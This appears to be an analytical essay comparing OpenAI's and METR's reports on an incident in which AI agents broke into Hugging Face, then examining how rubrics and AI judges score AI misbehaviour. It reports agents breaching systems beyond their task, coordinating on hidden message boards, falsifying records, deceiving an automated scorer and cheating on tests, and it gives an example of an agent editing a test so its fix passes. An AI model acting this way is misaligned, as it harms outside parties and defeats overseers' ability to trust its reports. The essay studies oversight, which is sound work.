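OpenAI criticised itself more than METR did over the underlying cause of the behaviour. It reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found that cheating had increased over the training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they should not have touched. It also admits that earlier warning signs could have prompted a quicker response. In June, for instance, its on-call staff investigated an alert about agents in the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it. METR makes neither criticism, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded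 training, safeguards and the company's response. At OpenAI's request, METR did consider whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and in effect concluded that it had. Someone who read only METR's report might therefore blame the test more than the training.

OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. METR could not check this claim because the agreement also excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI's own chronology casts some doubt on the claim, because agents had been using improvised message boards since May and gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system in June. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. These experiments were preliminary, and no outside evaluator has reported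 repeating them.

OpenAI stresses that an internal research model, which it never meant to release, did most of the damage. This claim suits the company, but METR's evidence supports it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### More data, a graver report

METR's view of the incident changed considerably in August, although the evaluator and its stake stayed the same. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew no confident conclusions in its first draft. After a second visit, METR understood the agents' reasoning better but still couldn't tell how sophisticated their coordination was. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message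 board. METR discovered the falsified records and pieced together the agents' larger joint projects only at this stage. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification.

METR had most of the relevant transcripts only on its third visit, so a report published after the second would have been milder. A reader might have attributed this to a wish to please OpenAI, although the missing transcripts would have been the more obvious explanation. OpenAI deserves some credit because it invited METR back twice and supplied evidence that made the final report worse for the company. But a developer that wanted a mild report could get one by choosing which transcripts to hand over, even if every rater were impartial.

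OpenAI and METR once measured the same thing on the same items. METR picked out 15 messages about the attack, searched the first 285 transcripts for the agents that wrote them, and traced three of the messages. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. The higher figure suited OpenAI because it made the transcripts it had supplied look more complete, but a more thorough search should also find more. A difference of three messages is too small to be strong evidence for either explanation. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and concluded that METR had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Admitting this went against OpenAI's own interest, and it led to the third visit.

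Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and people couldn't read them all in the time available. METR therefore left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

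METR worries that this made its report too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. It also worries about the opposite error, because the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. METR noticed no specific lies from GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. Experiments with AI judges suggest that hiding the developer's name would not have helped much.

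Both reports conclude that the agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer but rarely tried to deceive people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR relied on searches by OpenAI's model and so did not reach its conclusion independently. METR notes that the conclusion matched the impression of OpenAI's researchers. A check with another company's model would have been more convincing, but OpenAI might have been reluctant to share confidential transcripts with a competitor.

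### Who set METR's terms

METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, and estimates that it spent about $400,000 of them. METR's standard policy allows it to accept credits but not payment. METR did not profit from the credits, since it used them on the investigation, but they could fund only analysis by OpenAI's models, a dependence that a rule against fees would not have prevented.

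OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed publicly for such investigations. METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed it to publish 30, and METR had to paraphrase the others it used. According to a statement at the top of the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

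OpenAI also gave four rounds of comments on drafts, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of those changes may have made the report more accurate, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than METR did. But emphasis and tone largely determine how serious an incident seems, and a developer has an interest in both.

METR says in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its claims and conclusions.

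METR's admission in the footnote is unusual. Most of the forensic experts in the 2013 experiment thought they were fairly free of bias, and the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues graded disclosed almost nothing about how auditors were chosen and paid. But readers can't correct for the effect, because METR doesn't identify the judgement calls or say which way they went. An evaluator's mission may also favour leniency, not just alarm. METR wants more outside investigations because it thinks they make AI safer, which gave it a reason to go easy on a company that had allowed one.

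Comparing METR's draft of 19 August with the version published a week later could show how much OpenAI's comments mattered. The two rest on essentially the same data, because METR had left OpenAI's offices by the time it submitted the draft. Readers who didn't know which was which could rate how serious the incident seemed in each. Lower ratings for the published version would suggest that OpenAI's comments had softened it, though corrected errors or METR's own second thoughts might explain some of the difference. Both organisations would need to release the draft for this test, including passages that OpenAI had removed.

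### Why the two reports can't show allegiance

The differences between the reports can't be attributed to the two sides' stakes alone, because the two sides also had different evidence and different purposes. OpenAI reviewed millions of records, including training runs, whereas METR had about 1,300 transcripts from a single week. OpenAI was also explaining what had gone wrong and what it would change, while METR was answering seven questions about the agents. Neither gave the behaviour a score, so nobody can calculate how far apart they were on severity or adjust for how strict each side generally is.

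The reports aren't independent of each other either. OpenAI acknowledges that work by METR and Redwood informed its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement excluded checking the report's claims, so any influence between the finished reports ran from METR to OpenAI. OpenAI also commented on METR's drafts. Both kinds of influence would tend to make the reports agree.

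A fairer comparison was possible. METR had a list of seven possible motives and 100 transcripts, and OpenAI had the same transcripts. If staff from each organisation had separately tagged all 100 using that list, the result would have been a small crossed study of a developer and an outside evaluator. It would have shown how far the two sides disagreed, though it couldn't have distinguished allegiance from strictness because it would have covered only one developer's agents.

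### Records of who tested what

Public records of AI test results contain scores from many developers and outsiders, but rarely from more than one party for the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, which leaves about 900 pairings with results from more than one party.

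Reuel and colleagues compared documentation for 180 pairings on which both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported. They checked whether each report gave the basic settings someone would need to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the model was allowed and how long its answers could be. On average, developers gave none of these settings and outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them. The comparison does not show whose scores were higher, which would be needed to test for allegiance.

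The team also looked for disagreements, defined as differences of more than 5% between scores. It found them in 7.2% of the pairings with more than one party. But among 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same metric, 94 (51.9%) contained a disagreement. The first rate may be so much lower because many of the pairings had no results on a common metric to compare.

Neither rate is evidence for or against allegiance, because neither records whether the developer's score was higher or lower than the outsiders'. A developer that always scores its own model higher than outsiders do would produce the same rate as one that scores it higher half the time and lower the other half. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test of 30 questions, a difference in two answers is enough to exceed it.

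Since the records are public, someone could count how often the developer's score was higher in the 180 pairings. If neither side were biased and there were no ties, the split should be close to 90 to 90, and a split of 104 to 76 would be just large enough to be statistically significant. Results for the same model or from the same developer aren't independent, so the actual threshold would be higher. Even a clear majority of higher scores from developers would be hard to interpret, because a developer may know how to get the best performance from its own model, and a researcher would need the missing settings to check that explanation. Most of these benchmarks also measure ability, where a developer wants a high score, and a bias there might not carry over to judgements of misconduct.

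A stake can also affect which tests anyone runs or reports. A company can avoid a bad score by leaving out a test, even if no rater is lenient. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, searched 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, for tests of bias, privacy, environmental impact and four other social effects. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers indicated that they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

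The finding that outsiders covered these subjects more broadly is less certain. The researchers collected developers' release reports regardless of content, but found many of the outside studies by searching for work on each of the social effects. An outside study that covered none of these effects would probably not have been included. Also, only developers had access to some of the information, such as where the training data came from and how much the model cost to build.

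### Developers that test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models and, for comparison, on some of their own. This is the closest developers have come to the two-by-two design in which raters from both companies score both companies' systems.

Anthropic judged that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but it had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Simple favouritism would not produce the first result. But the exercise can't rule out bias, because the two companies used different tests. If Anthropic's tests happened to suit reasoning models such as o3, that could have hidden a preference for Claude. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish an assessment of its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. Repeating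 the exercise with the companies exchanging transcripts and scoring the same ones would be much more informative and would require no new tests.

### A stake in alarm

The pressures on METR mostly favoured a mild report, but critics of AI safety research worry about the opposite bias. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and too readily described behaviour in human terms. They also noted that much scheming research came from a small, close-knit community that already believed dangerous AI might be near, and whose members might over-interpret what they saw.

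Parts of this criticism apply to METR's report. It describes agents as altruistic towards their "peers" and excited by their discoveries, and it took many of its examples from passages that an AI analyst had picked out as interesting. It also lacked a comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's transcripts came almost entirely from the 1,200 or so that used the message board, which is at most about 6% of the total if there were at least 20,000 agents. METR's data therefore can't show what distinguished those agents from the rest. OpenAI's figures are more useful for this, because they compare solved with unsolved tasks and show that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

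The criticism is weaker against the main finding. Many studies of scheming place a model in an invented situation, and sceptics can reasonably ask whether the researchers steered it towards the result. Nobody staged the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An evaluator's wish to warn people could have affected METR's account of why the agents broke in, but not whether the break-in happened.

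Some checks matter more when an evaluator has an interest in raising alarm, although neither that interest nor an interest in reassurance makes a finding false. METR made several of these checks. It reported how many agents showed each behaviour, stated where AI analysts had done the work, and looked for evidence against its own concerns, such as agents that refused to take part. It found one agent that decided not to join and another that limited what it would do, but concluded that ethical doubts rarely changed the agents' behaviour.

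### Rules for independence

Proposals for independent evaluation, such as those in *Frontier AI Auditing* and by Kalkar and colleagues, concentrate on keeping an evaluator's pay independent of its findings. METR's arrangement with OpenAI meets that condition because it involved no fee. But METR reports that its judgement calls were affected by the hope that developers would keep inviting outside evaluators in, an influence that rules about payment can't remove.

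*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would give the evaluator full editorial control, whereas OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. A company has legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, so a complete ban on redactions seems unrealistic. The evaluator could instead show the unredacted report to a neutral third party, who would decide whether each removal was justified. METR's solution, a public statement about whether the redactions mattered, is simpler but relies on the judgement of an organisation that wants to be invited back.

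A developer could also make access independent of the findings by committing in advance to a fixed number of investigations, or by letting an outside body choose the evaluator for each one. Evaluators would then have less to fear from writing a harsh report. An outside body assigned the auditors in Gujarat's pollution audits, though only alongside other reforms. A developer could still influence the result through the dates, the questions and the choice of recordings, all of which mattered in METR's investigation.

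Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these rules changes how evaluators score AI behaviour. A small trial could give several evaluators the same old transcripts and randomly choose some of them to be told that the developer will comment on their drafts. It would probably understate the effect of a real relationship with a developer, because evaluators have little to lose over a closed incident. But it could show whether expecting a developer's comments is enough to change a score.

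There also seems to be no published case of a regulator rescoring recordings that a developer had already scored. The records behind *Evaluation Cards* would be of little help in finding one, because they classify sources only as first-party or third-party, which puts a government agency in the same category as a university. Neither report on the Hugging Face incident describes a regulator reading the transcripts. A regulator with the legal power to demand transcripts would not need an invitation and could choose its own dates and questions. It would therefore be free of the pressure that METR disclosed, though it might still fear blame for an earlier approval.

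## Whether scored rubrics reduce the differences

Rules about fees and access change what an evaluator stands to gain or lose, while a rubric is meant to limit how much those stakes affect the score. People who recommend rubrics often fail to distinguish three claims: that raters using a rubric agree more, that allegiance affects their scores less, and that their scores are more often correct.

A rubric can improve agreement between raters, limit the effect of allegiance, or produce accurate scores without doing the other two. Suppose a developer writes a rubric under which raters flag tampering only if the agent writes that it intends to deceive someone. Raters from every side would clear almost every recording. They would agree nearly perfectly, but their scores would all be biased the way the developer wanted. An auditor might instead write that an agent fails if it edits any test file.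 That rule leaves little room for allegiance to affect the scores, but it would also fail an agent whose user had asked for the edit.

### One recording under two criteria

In the checkout recording, a coding agent couldn't fix a bug in a shop's discount, changed the expected price in the test from £180 to £200 and reported that the bug was gone. A vague criterion for it might be "How dishonest was the agent, from 1 to 10?" Raters would have to decide for themselves what dishonesty is and how much each part of the transcript matters. An itemised rubric might replace this with four yes-or-no questions and award points for each yes. The table shows two ways of setting the points.

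| Question | Answer | Points, version A | Points, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent change a test's expected result? | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Did it report the fault as fixed while customers still paid the wrong price? | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Did it change files outside the project? | No | 3 | 1 |
| Did it delete or alter any logs? | No | 3 | 1 |
| **Score out of 10** | | **4** | **8** |

Raters can answer all four questions from the file history and the agent's final message, so a developer's rater and an auditor's rater should rarely disagree about them. But the same answers add up to 4 under version A and 8 under version B, a gap as large as the one between the two raters who gave this recording a 3 and a 7 on a general scale. Whoever set the points for the itemised rubric now has the discretion that the raters had on the general scale.

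Raters also keep some discretion. The agent wrote in its working notes that the expected figure may be out of date, and the rubric has no rule on whether notes count as evidence. A careful rubric author would probably want to excuse an agent for correcting a test that really is out of date. But if the author adds "unless the agent had good reason to think the figure was wrong", a developer's rater can cite the note and take off two or four points.

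Intent is harder still. None of the four questions is about it, which is largely why raters would agree on the answers. An agent that made an honest mistake in its report therefore gets the same points as one that lied. Adding the question "Did the agent know that its report was false?" would bring back the original disagreement on that item.

Real rubrics contain many choices of this kind. Under the rules Casey and colleagues wrote for their game, an agent that proposes the deadly room to another agent commits a deceptive act even if it also gives a warning, and the game then counts as mixed. An agent that has already warned about the room commits no deceptive act if it only endorses someone else's plan to send a player there. The team also had to decide whether to judge an agent by everything it wrote or only by the messages that reached the other players, and this choice changed the classification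 of 13 of 392 games.

### What rubrics do for human raters

Most research on whether rubrics help people agree comes from education. A 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they have separate criteria, are written for a specific task and come with worked examples or rater training. It did not conclude that a rubric alone makes a judgement valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010) found that rubrics can lead raters to interpret students' work in a relatively similar way, and called for more rigorous research and more attention to validity. These findings support the claim that rubrics increase agreement, but give some reason to doubt that they make scores correct. Neither review's conclusions are about raters with opposing interests.

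The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario's guide to writing rubrics (HEQCO, 2020) draws on the 2007 review to compare rubrics with separate criteria against those with one overall scale. Separate criteria are often more accurate for judging an individual, while an overall scale is easier and cheaper when only the results for a large group matter. For AI behaviour, this would favour separate criteria when one recording could stop a release, and perhaps an overall scale for tracking how often a model misbehaves across thousands of recordings. But an overall scale is riskier when raters have stakes, because averaging their scores doesn't remove a bias they share.

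A written scale and some training don't guarantee agreement. The psychiatrists who rated AI replies about mental health had both and still agreed poorly. Their scale applied to any reply to any message, whereas education research supports using criteria written for the task. A specific criterion such as "The reply tells the user that it comes from an AI" would have settled most of their disagreement about stating limits, but only by adopting the strictest psychiatrist's standard, and the most lenient one could reasonably have objected.

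There is less evidence on whether rubrics reduce allegiance. In the 2013 forensic experiment, allegiance affected the fact-counting Static-99R less than the trait-based PCL-R. The researchers assigned sides at random and every expert used both instruments, so the experiment came close to varying the rubric and the stake together. But the instruments measure different things, so it doesn't show whether rewriting a vague scale as a list of facts would reduce the effect of allegiance. The German experiment on witness credibility varied both the client and the method, but its structured method only organised the evidence, and the experts still gave one overall rating.

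A cleaner test would randomly assign each rater a client and either the vague or the itemised version of the same criterion, then check whether the itemised version shrinks the score gap between raters with different clients. Higher overall agreement wouldn't be enough, because a rubric can remove a lot of random disagreement without reducing raters' bias towards their clients.

### The same advice scored with and without a rubric

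With AI raters, researchers can easily add or remove a rubric while keeping the material the same. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four open-source models write treatment advice for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The models then scored all the advice on seven questions, such as whether it took account of the patient's weight.

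In one condition, the raters gave each answer a number from 0 to 100, with only a general description of what different scores mean. In the other, they had a list of the decisions that the particular patient required and gave each item 0, 1 or 2, and a formula converted the marks into a percentage.

The rubric lowered average scores for the seven questions from between 74 and 78 to between 27 and 66. Nemotron's average fell by 22.3 points and Gemma 4's by 45.7, with the other two raters in between. If a developer used one procedure and an auditor used the other, their scores would differ by far more than any allegiance effect described so far, even if both used the same AI rater.

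Whether the rubric improved agreement between the raters is less clear. Without it, Gemma 4 gave scores 11.5 to 14.7 points higher than Qwen 3.5's, depending on the question. With it, Gemma 4's scores ranged from 7.1 points below Qwen 3.5's to 1.1 points above. But the gap between GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 grew on every question, by a factor of 1.6 to 6.6, and the variation in Nemotron's scores from one run to the next more than doubled. The rubric also spread out the scores, so the intraclass correlation could be higher even if the gap in points was larger.

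The wider spread was partly useful. Some of the advice came from models that could consult reference documents, and the researchers expected this advice to be better. The gap between this advice and the rest was 10 to 17 points without the rubric and 20 to 72 points with it. Baek and colleagues attribute the change to the match between the advice from models with documents and the rubric's criteria. If the documents and the rubric covered the same guidelines, part of the increase in the gap came from the study's design.

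With a rubric, whoever wrote the rater's instructions could also still influence the score. Telling the raters to be strict instead of lenient lowered scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points without the rubric and by 4.2 to 8.2 points with it. This increase is roughly proportional to the wider spread of scores with the rubric. A developer and an auditor could therefore use the same rubric and model and still get different results if their instructions differed by one sentence on strictness.

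Gemma 4 scored its own advice 0.9 points above the other models' advice without the rubric and 4.4 points below it with the rubric. This change does not show that the rubric reduced Gemma 4's self-preference, because the comparison does not account for quality. With the rubric, Gemma 4's advice scored lower than Qwen 3.5's on every question in the pooled analysis, so Gemma 4 may have scored its own advice lower because it was worse. To see whether self-preference changed, we would need to compare Gemma 4's scores for its own advice with the other raters' scores for the same advice.

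Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the effect of the rubric's content from that of the change in answer format. The study also has no clinicians' scores for the advice, so it doesn't show that 40 is more accurate than 75. The paper discloses that Baek runs a medical AI company whose internal research uses the scoring framework.

### Self-preference when every criterion is checkable

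In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether AI judges still favour their own output when a program can establish the right answer. Twelve models completed two sets of tasks, then judged their own and one another's answers. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the researchers treated each of 5,685 software tests as a yes-or-no criterion. The judges had to decide by reading the answers, while a program supplied the correct verdicts.

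For each judge and each model, the overestimation rate is

O = failed criteria that the judge marked as met / all criteria the output really failed

The self-preference ratio then compares the judge's rate for its own output with its average rate for models from other families:

R = O(own output) / average O(unrelated models)

A ratio of 1 means that the judge misses its own failures as often as other models' failures. The judge's strictness mostly cancels out, because a lenient judge has a high miss rate for both. The ratio excludes other models from the judge's own family.

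On the software tests, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval the effect was much weaker. Eleven ratios were above 1, but most of their confidence intervals included 1. These are some of the results for software:

| Judge | Own failures it passed | Unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio | Accuracy on all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
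| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is compatible with its 97% accuracy because the two figures come from different sets of verdicts. GPT-5's programs failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures. That is 38% of its failures but only 2.3% of its verdicts on its own work. The accuracy figure also covers the other eleven models' programs and all the tests that programs passed. The ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5 hardly ever missed an unrelated model's failure, which makes the denominator tiny.

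Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, and its ratio was only 1.7 because it also missed so many of the other models' failures. The ratio measures how uneven a judge's errors are, but it is a poor measure of how much harm they do. If GPT-5 had marked its own programs without failing any correct ones, its pass rate would have risen from 94.1% to 96.3%. That increase hardly matters for a ranking of programming ability, but missing more than a third of the failures, as GPT-5 would have done, matters a great deal in a search for misconduct, where the failures are what the evaluator is looking for.

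A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot, and the better models' failures were concentrated among the programs that all the judges found difficult. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5's program and a comparable model's program had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own program 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on the comparison. So difficulty accounts for some of the 20, but not all of it.

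The remainder could come from repeated mistakes rather than loyalty. A model that misread a problem when writing a program will probably misread it again when judging, and so mark the program correct. The nine open-weight judges had a combined ratio of 1.9 on programs they identified as their own and 0.7 on their other programs. They may favour work they recognise, or a program may look familiar to a judge when it follows the judge's own reasoning. Familiar wording explains less here than in the earlier study of family bias. Among the outputs that judges found most predictable, the ratio on code was still about 1.5.

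When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before judging the IFEval answers, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but it also became more partial, with its ratio rising from 1.0 to about 1.6. A developer could honestly report the gain in accuracy without mentioning the increase in partiality.

### Rubrics compared with other ways of answering

Pombal and colleagues also had the nine open-weight judges score the IFEval answers in different formats. In rubric scoring, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion. In direct scoring, it gave one figure for how many criteria the answer met, and in pairwise comparison, it chose the better of two answers. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other two, perhaps because a judge can recognise its own answer more easily next to another model's. Rubric and direct scoring were about equally biased. Judging one criterion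 at a time led to slightly more self-preference than judging them all together.

The judges saw the same list of criteria in all three formats, and only the way they answered varied. Even the direct-scoring judges had exact criteria, unlike a rater who is asked a vague question about how bad some behaviour was. The comparison therefore suggests that ticking boxes separately adds little protection once the criteria are explicit, but it doesn't show what the criteria themselves contribute.

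On the software tests, a voting panel of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the panel's improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. Self-preference probably doesn't explain most of the remaining 4.2, because GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so at least two other judges must have made the same mistake whenever the panel wrongly passed one of its programs. The five judges' errors also coincided more often than chance would predict on tests that every model's program had failed, where any difference between a judge's verdicts is an error.

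Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their claim that much of a panel's benefit comes from accurate judges. They averaged the members' individual ratios instead of calculating a ratio for their joint vote, and found that panels with more accurate members had higher averages. GPT-5, the most accurate judge of code and by far the most uneven, probably explains most of that difference.

### Criteria that need judgement

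HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is closer to the scoring of behaviour. It has 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by doctors, and many of them concern tone or context. Five AI judges were compared with doctors on a set of verdicts, and their agreement scored between 0.61 and 0.68, where guessing would give about 0.5 and perfect agreement 1. Some of the shortfall probably comes from disagreement among the doctors. Scorers can evidently still disagree about whether a response meets a yes-or-no criterion, even one written by an expert.

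Pombal and colleagues had no program to supply the right answers, so they used the majority vote of five judges as their reference. They measured how far each judge's score for each model differed from this reference, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6, but five of the twelve judges underrated themselves.

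The largest figure comes from the smallest model in its family, and part of it may come from poor judgement. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad scores strong models too low and weak ones too high. Gemma 3 4B marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points, and its own answers were among the weaker ones. But poor judgement doesn't explain the whole figure, because the two Llama models were even weaker and Gemma gave them less than two extra points each.

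GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus would not have changed its rank, since it led the next model by about eight points on the reference score. Lower in the ranking, four models were within 3.5 points of each other, and a bonus of that size could have moved the lowest of them above the other three.

Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, so a "yes" lowers the model's score, and judges favoured their own output slightly more on these. The odds of an undeserved favourable verdict on a judge's own output were about 8% higher than expected from how these criteria affected verdicts on other models' output. The effect is small, but it is relevant here because a rubric for AI misconduct consists almost entirely of such criteria.

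### Judges that keep their own definition

A rubric can reduce differences only if raters apply it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 AI judges written safety policies and asked them to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, even neutral questions about a sensitive subject, such as a request for resources on self-harm, counted as unsafe.

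On a set of 779 requests in four languages, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5%, including any changes in the wrong direction. When the researchers removed the ordinary policy, accuracy hardly changed. The judges had apparently been using the definition of safety they had learned in training, and the ordinary policy had seemed to work because it agreed with that definition.

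When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well, so their earlier failures did not come from a general inability to follow instructions. Most of them could also apply an absurd policy under which only requests about ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and a few others still flagged some seriously harmful requests that it allowed.

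An outside evaluator that writes its own rubric and has a developer's model apply it may therefore get scores that largely reflect the developer's view of safety. This also makes agreement between organisations harder to interpret. A developer and an auditor could write quite different rubrics, use the same AI judge and get nearly identical scores because the judge followed neither rubric closely.

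A judge's resistance to a rubric's definitions also has a benefit, because a judge that accepted any definition would accept one written to excuse a particular product. An evaluator can test how closely a judge follows the rubric by changing one rule, working out which verdicts should change, and counting how many do.

### Who writes the rule

The choice of scoring rule can change a result greatly even when raters agree. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on whether METR counted cheating attempts as failures, left them out or counted them as successes. Raters could agree on whether the model cheated and whether the result passed the test in every run, with a kappa of 1, and still report any of the three estimates. No measure of agreement would therefore show whether an evaluator's stake had influenced the choice of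 rule.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. R&D World reports that the resulting confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

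A developer selling a capable product gains from the rule that gives the higher figure, and so does an evaluator that wants to warn people about rapid progress. A developer that needs to stay below a danger threshold gains from the rule that gives the lower figure. Two opponents could therefore agree on a rule for opposite reasons, so their agreement would not show that the rule was fair.

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, so it didn't have to invent a rule after seeing the result, and it published all three estimates. These protections are good but incomplete, because the figures also depended on how METR detected cheating, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

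Who writes a rubric can matter even when the writers are independent experts. Doctors wrote and weighted the HealthBench criteria, but OpenAI built the test. Of the twelve models, GPT-5 had the highest reference score, 71 out of 100, and the next highest, 63, also went to an OpenAI model. These two models may well have given the best answers. But if a developer's idea of a good answer affects both how it trains its models and how it designs a test, its models will do well on that test even when the raters are impartial.

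Joint drafting would let each side object to the other's rules. But the two sides may settle a disagreement with wording that each can interpret differently, as often happens in contracts and treaties. For example, a developer and an auditor might both accept "tampering without good reason", but their raters might then disagree on every difficult recording. The drafters could test for this by having raters from both sides score a few ambiguous recordings before anyone adopts the rubric.

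### Features worth building into a rubric

Evidence supports some design choices, though most of it concerns either inter-rater agreement or AI judges. Only the forensic comparison involves people who worked for opposing sides.

| Feature | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about recorded facts | Allegiance had less effect on the Static-99R than on the PCL-R | Leaves out intent, which may be what matters most |
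| Criteria for the specific task, with examples and rater training | Education reviews found more reliable scoring | Raters learn the trainer's own reading, with any lean it has |
| A program in place of a judge wherever one can check the answer | Judges in the study by Pombal and colleagues missed their own failures on exact criteria | Covers only what a program can check |
| A panel of judges from several developers | GPT-5's ratio on code fell from 20.2 to 4.2 | Judges share mistakes, and IFEval showed no clear gain |
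| Neutral labels in place of "safe" and "unsafe" | Alloula and colleagues found that judges followed altered policies more than twice as well | Untested on people, or on recordings of agents |
| Removal of criteria on which judges disagree | Self-preference fell on IFEval | May delete the hardest and most important criteria |

Dropping a criterion because raters disagree about it can discard important information. Raters might disagree about whether an agent meant to deceive its user but agree completely about whether it used the right file format. If an evaluator kept only the file format criterion, its scores would be very reliable but would contain no information about deception. It seems better to rewrite the disputed criterion, or to report it separately and show the disagreement.

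Three other safeguards seem sensible, but none of the studies above tested whether they reduce the effect of a stake. An evaluator could fix the weights and exceptions before anyone sees the recordings, so that nobody can choose them to suit a result. Somebody with no stake in the outcome could set them. The evaluator could also publish the score under each serious alternative rule, as METR did.

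Keeping the raters' answers separate from the rules that combine them is probably the most useful of these untested ideas. Casey and colleagues had AI judges label each message without knowing who had sent it or how the game ended, then used fixed rules to turn the labels into a category. The team can change a rule and recalculate every result without asking the judges again. If a developer published its raters' answers, a regulator could apply its own weights, and the two could see whether they disagreed about what the agent did or about how much it mattered.

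However, publishing the rules in advance lets a developer train its model to avoid the acts that lose points and nothing else. An agent that has learned not to edit test files might write a program that recognises the £200 test order and returns £180 for it alone. The agent would lose no points for tampering, but every other customer would still pay full price. Evaluators could keep some criteria secret or change them between tests, but then outsiders couldn't check the rules for bias until afterwards.
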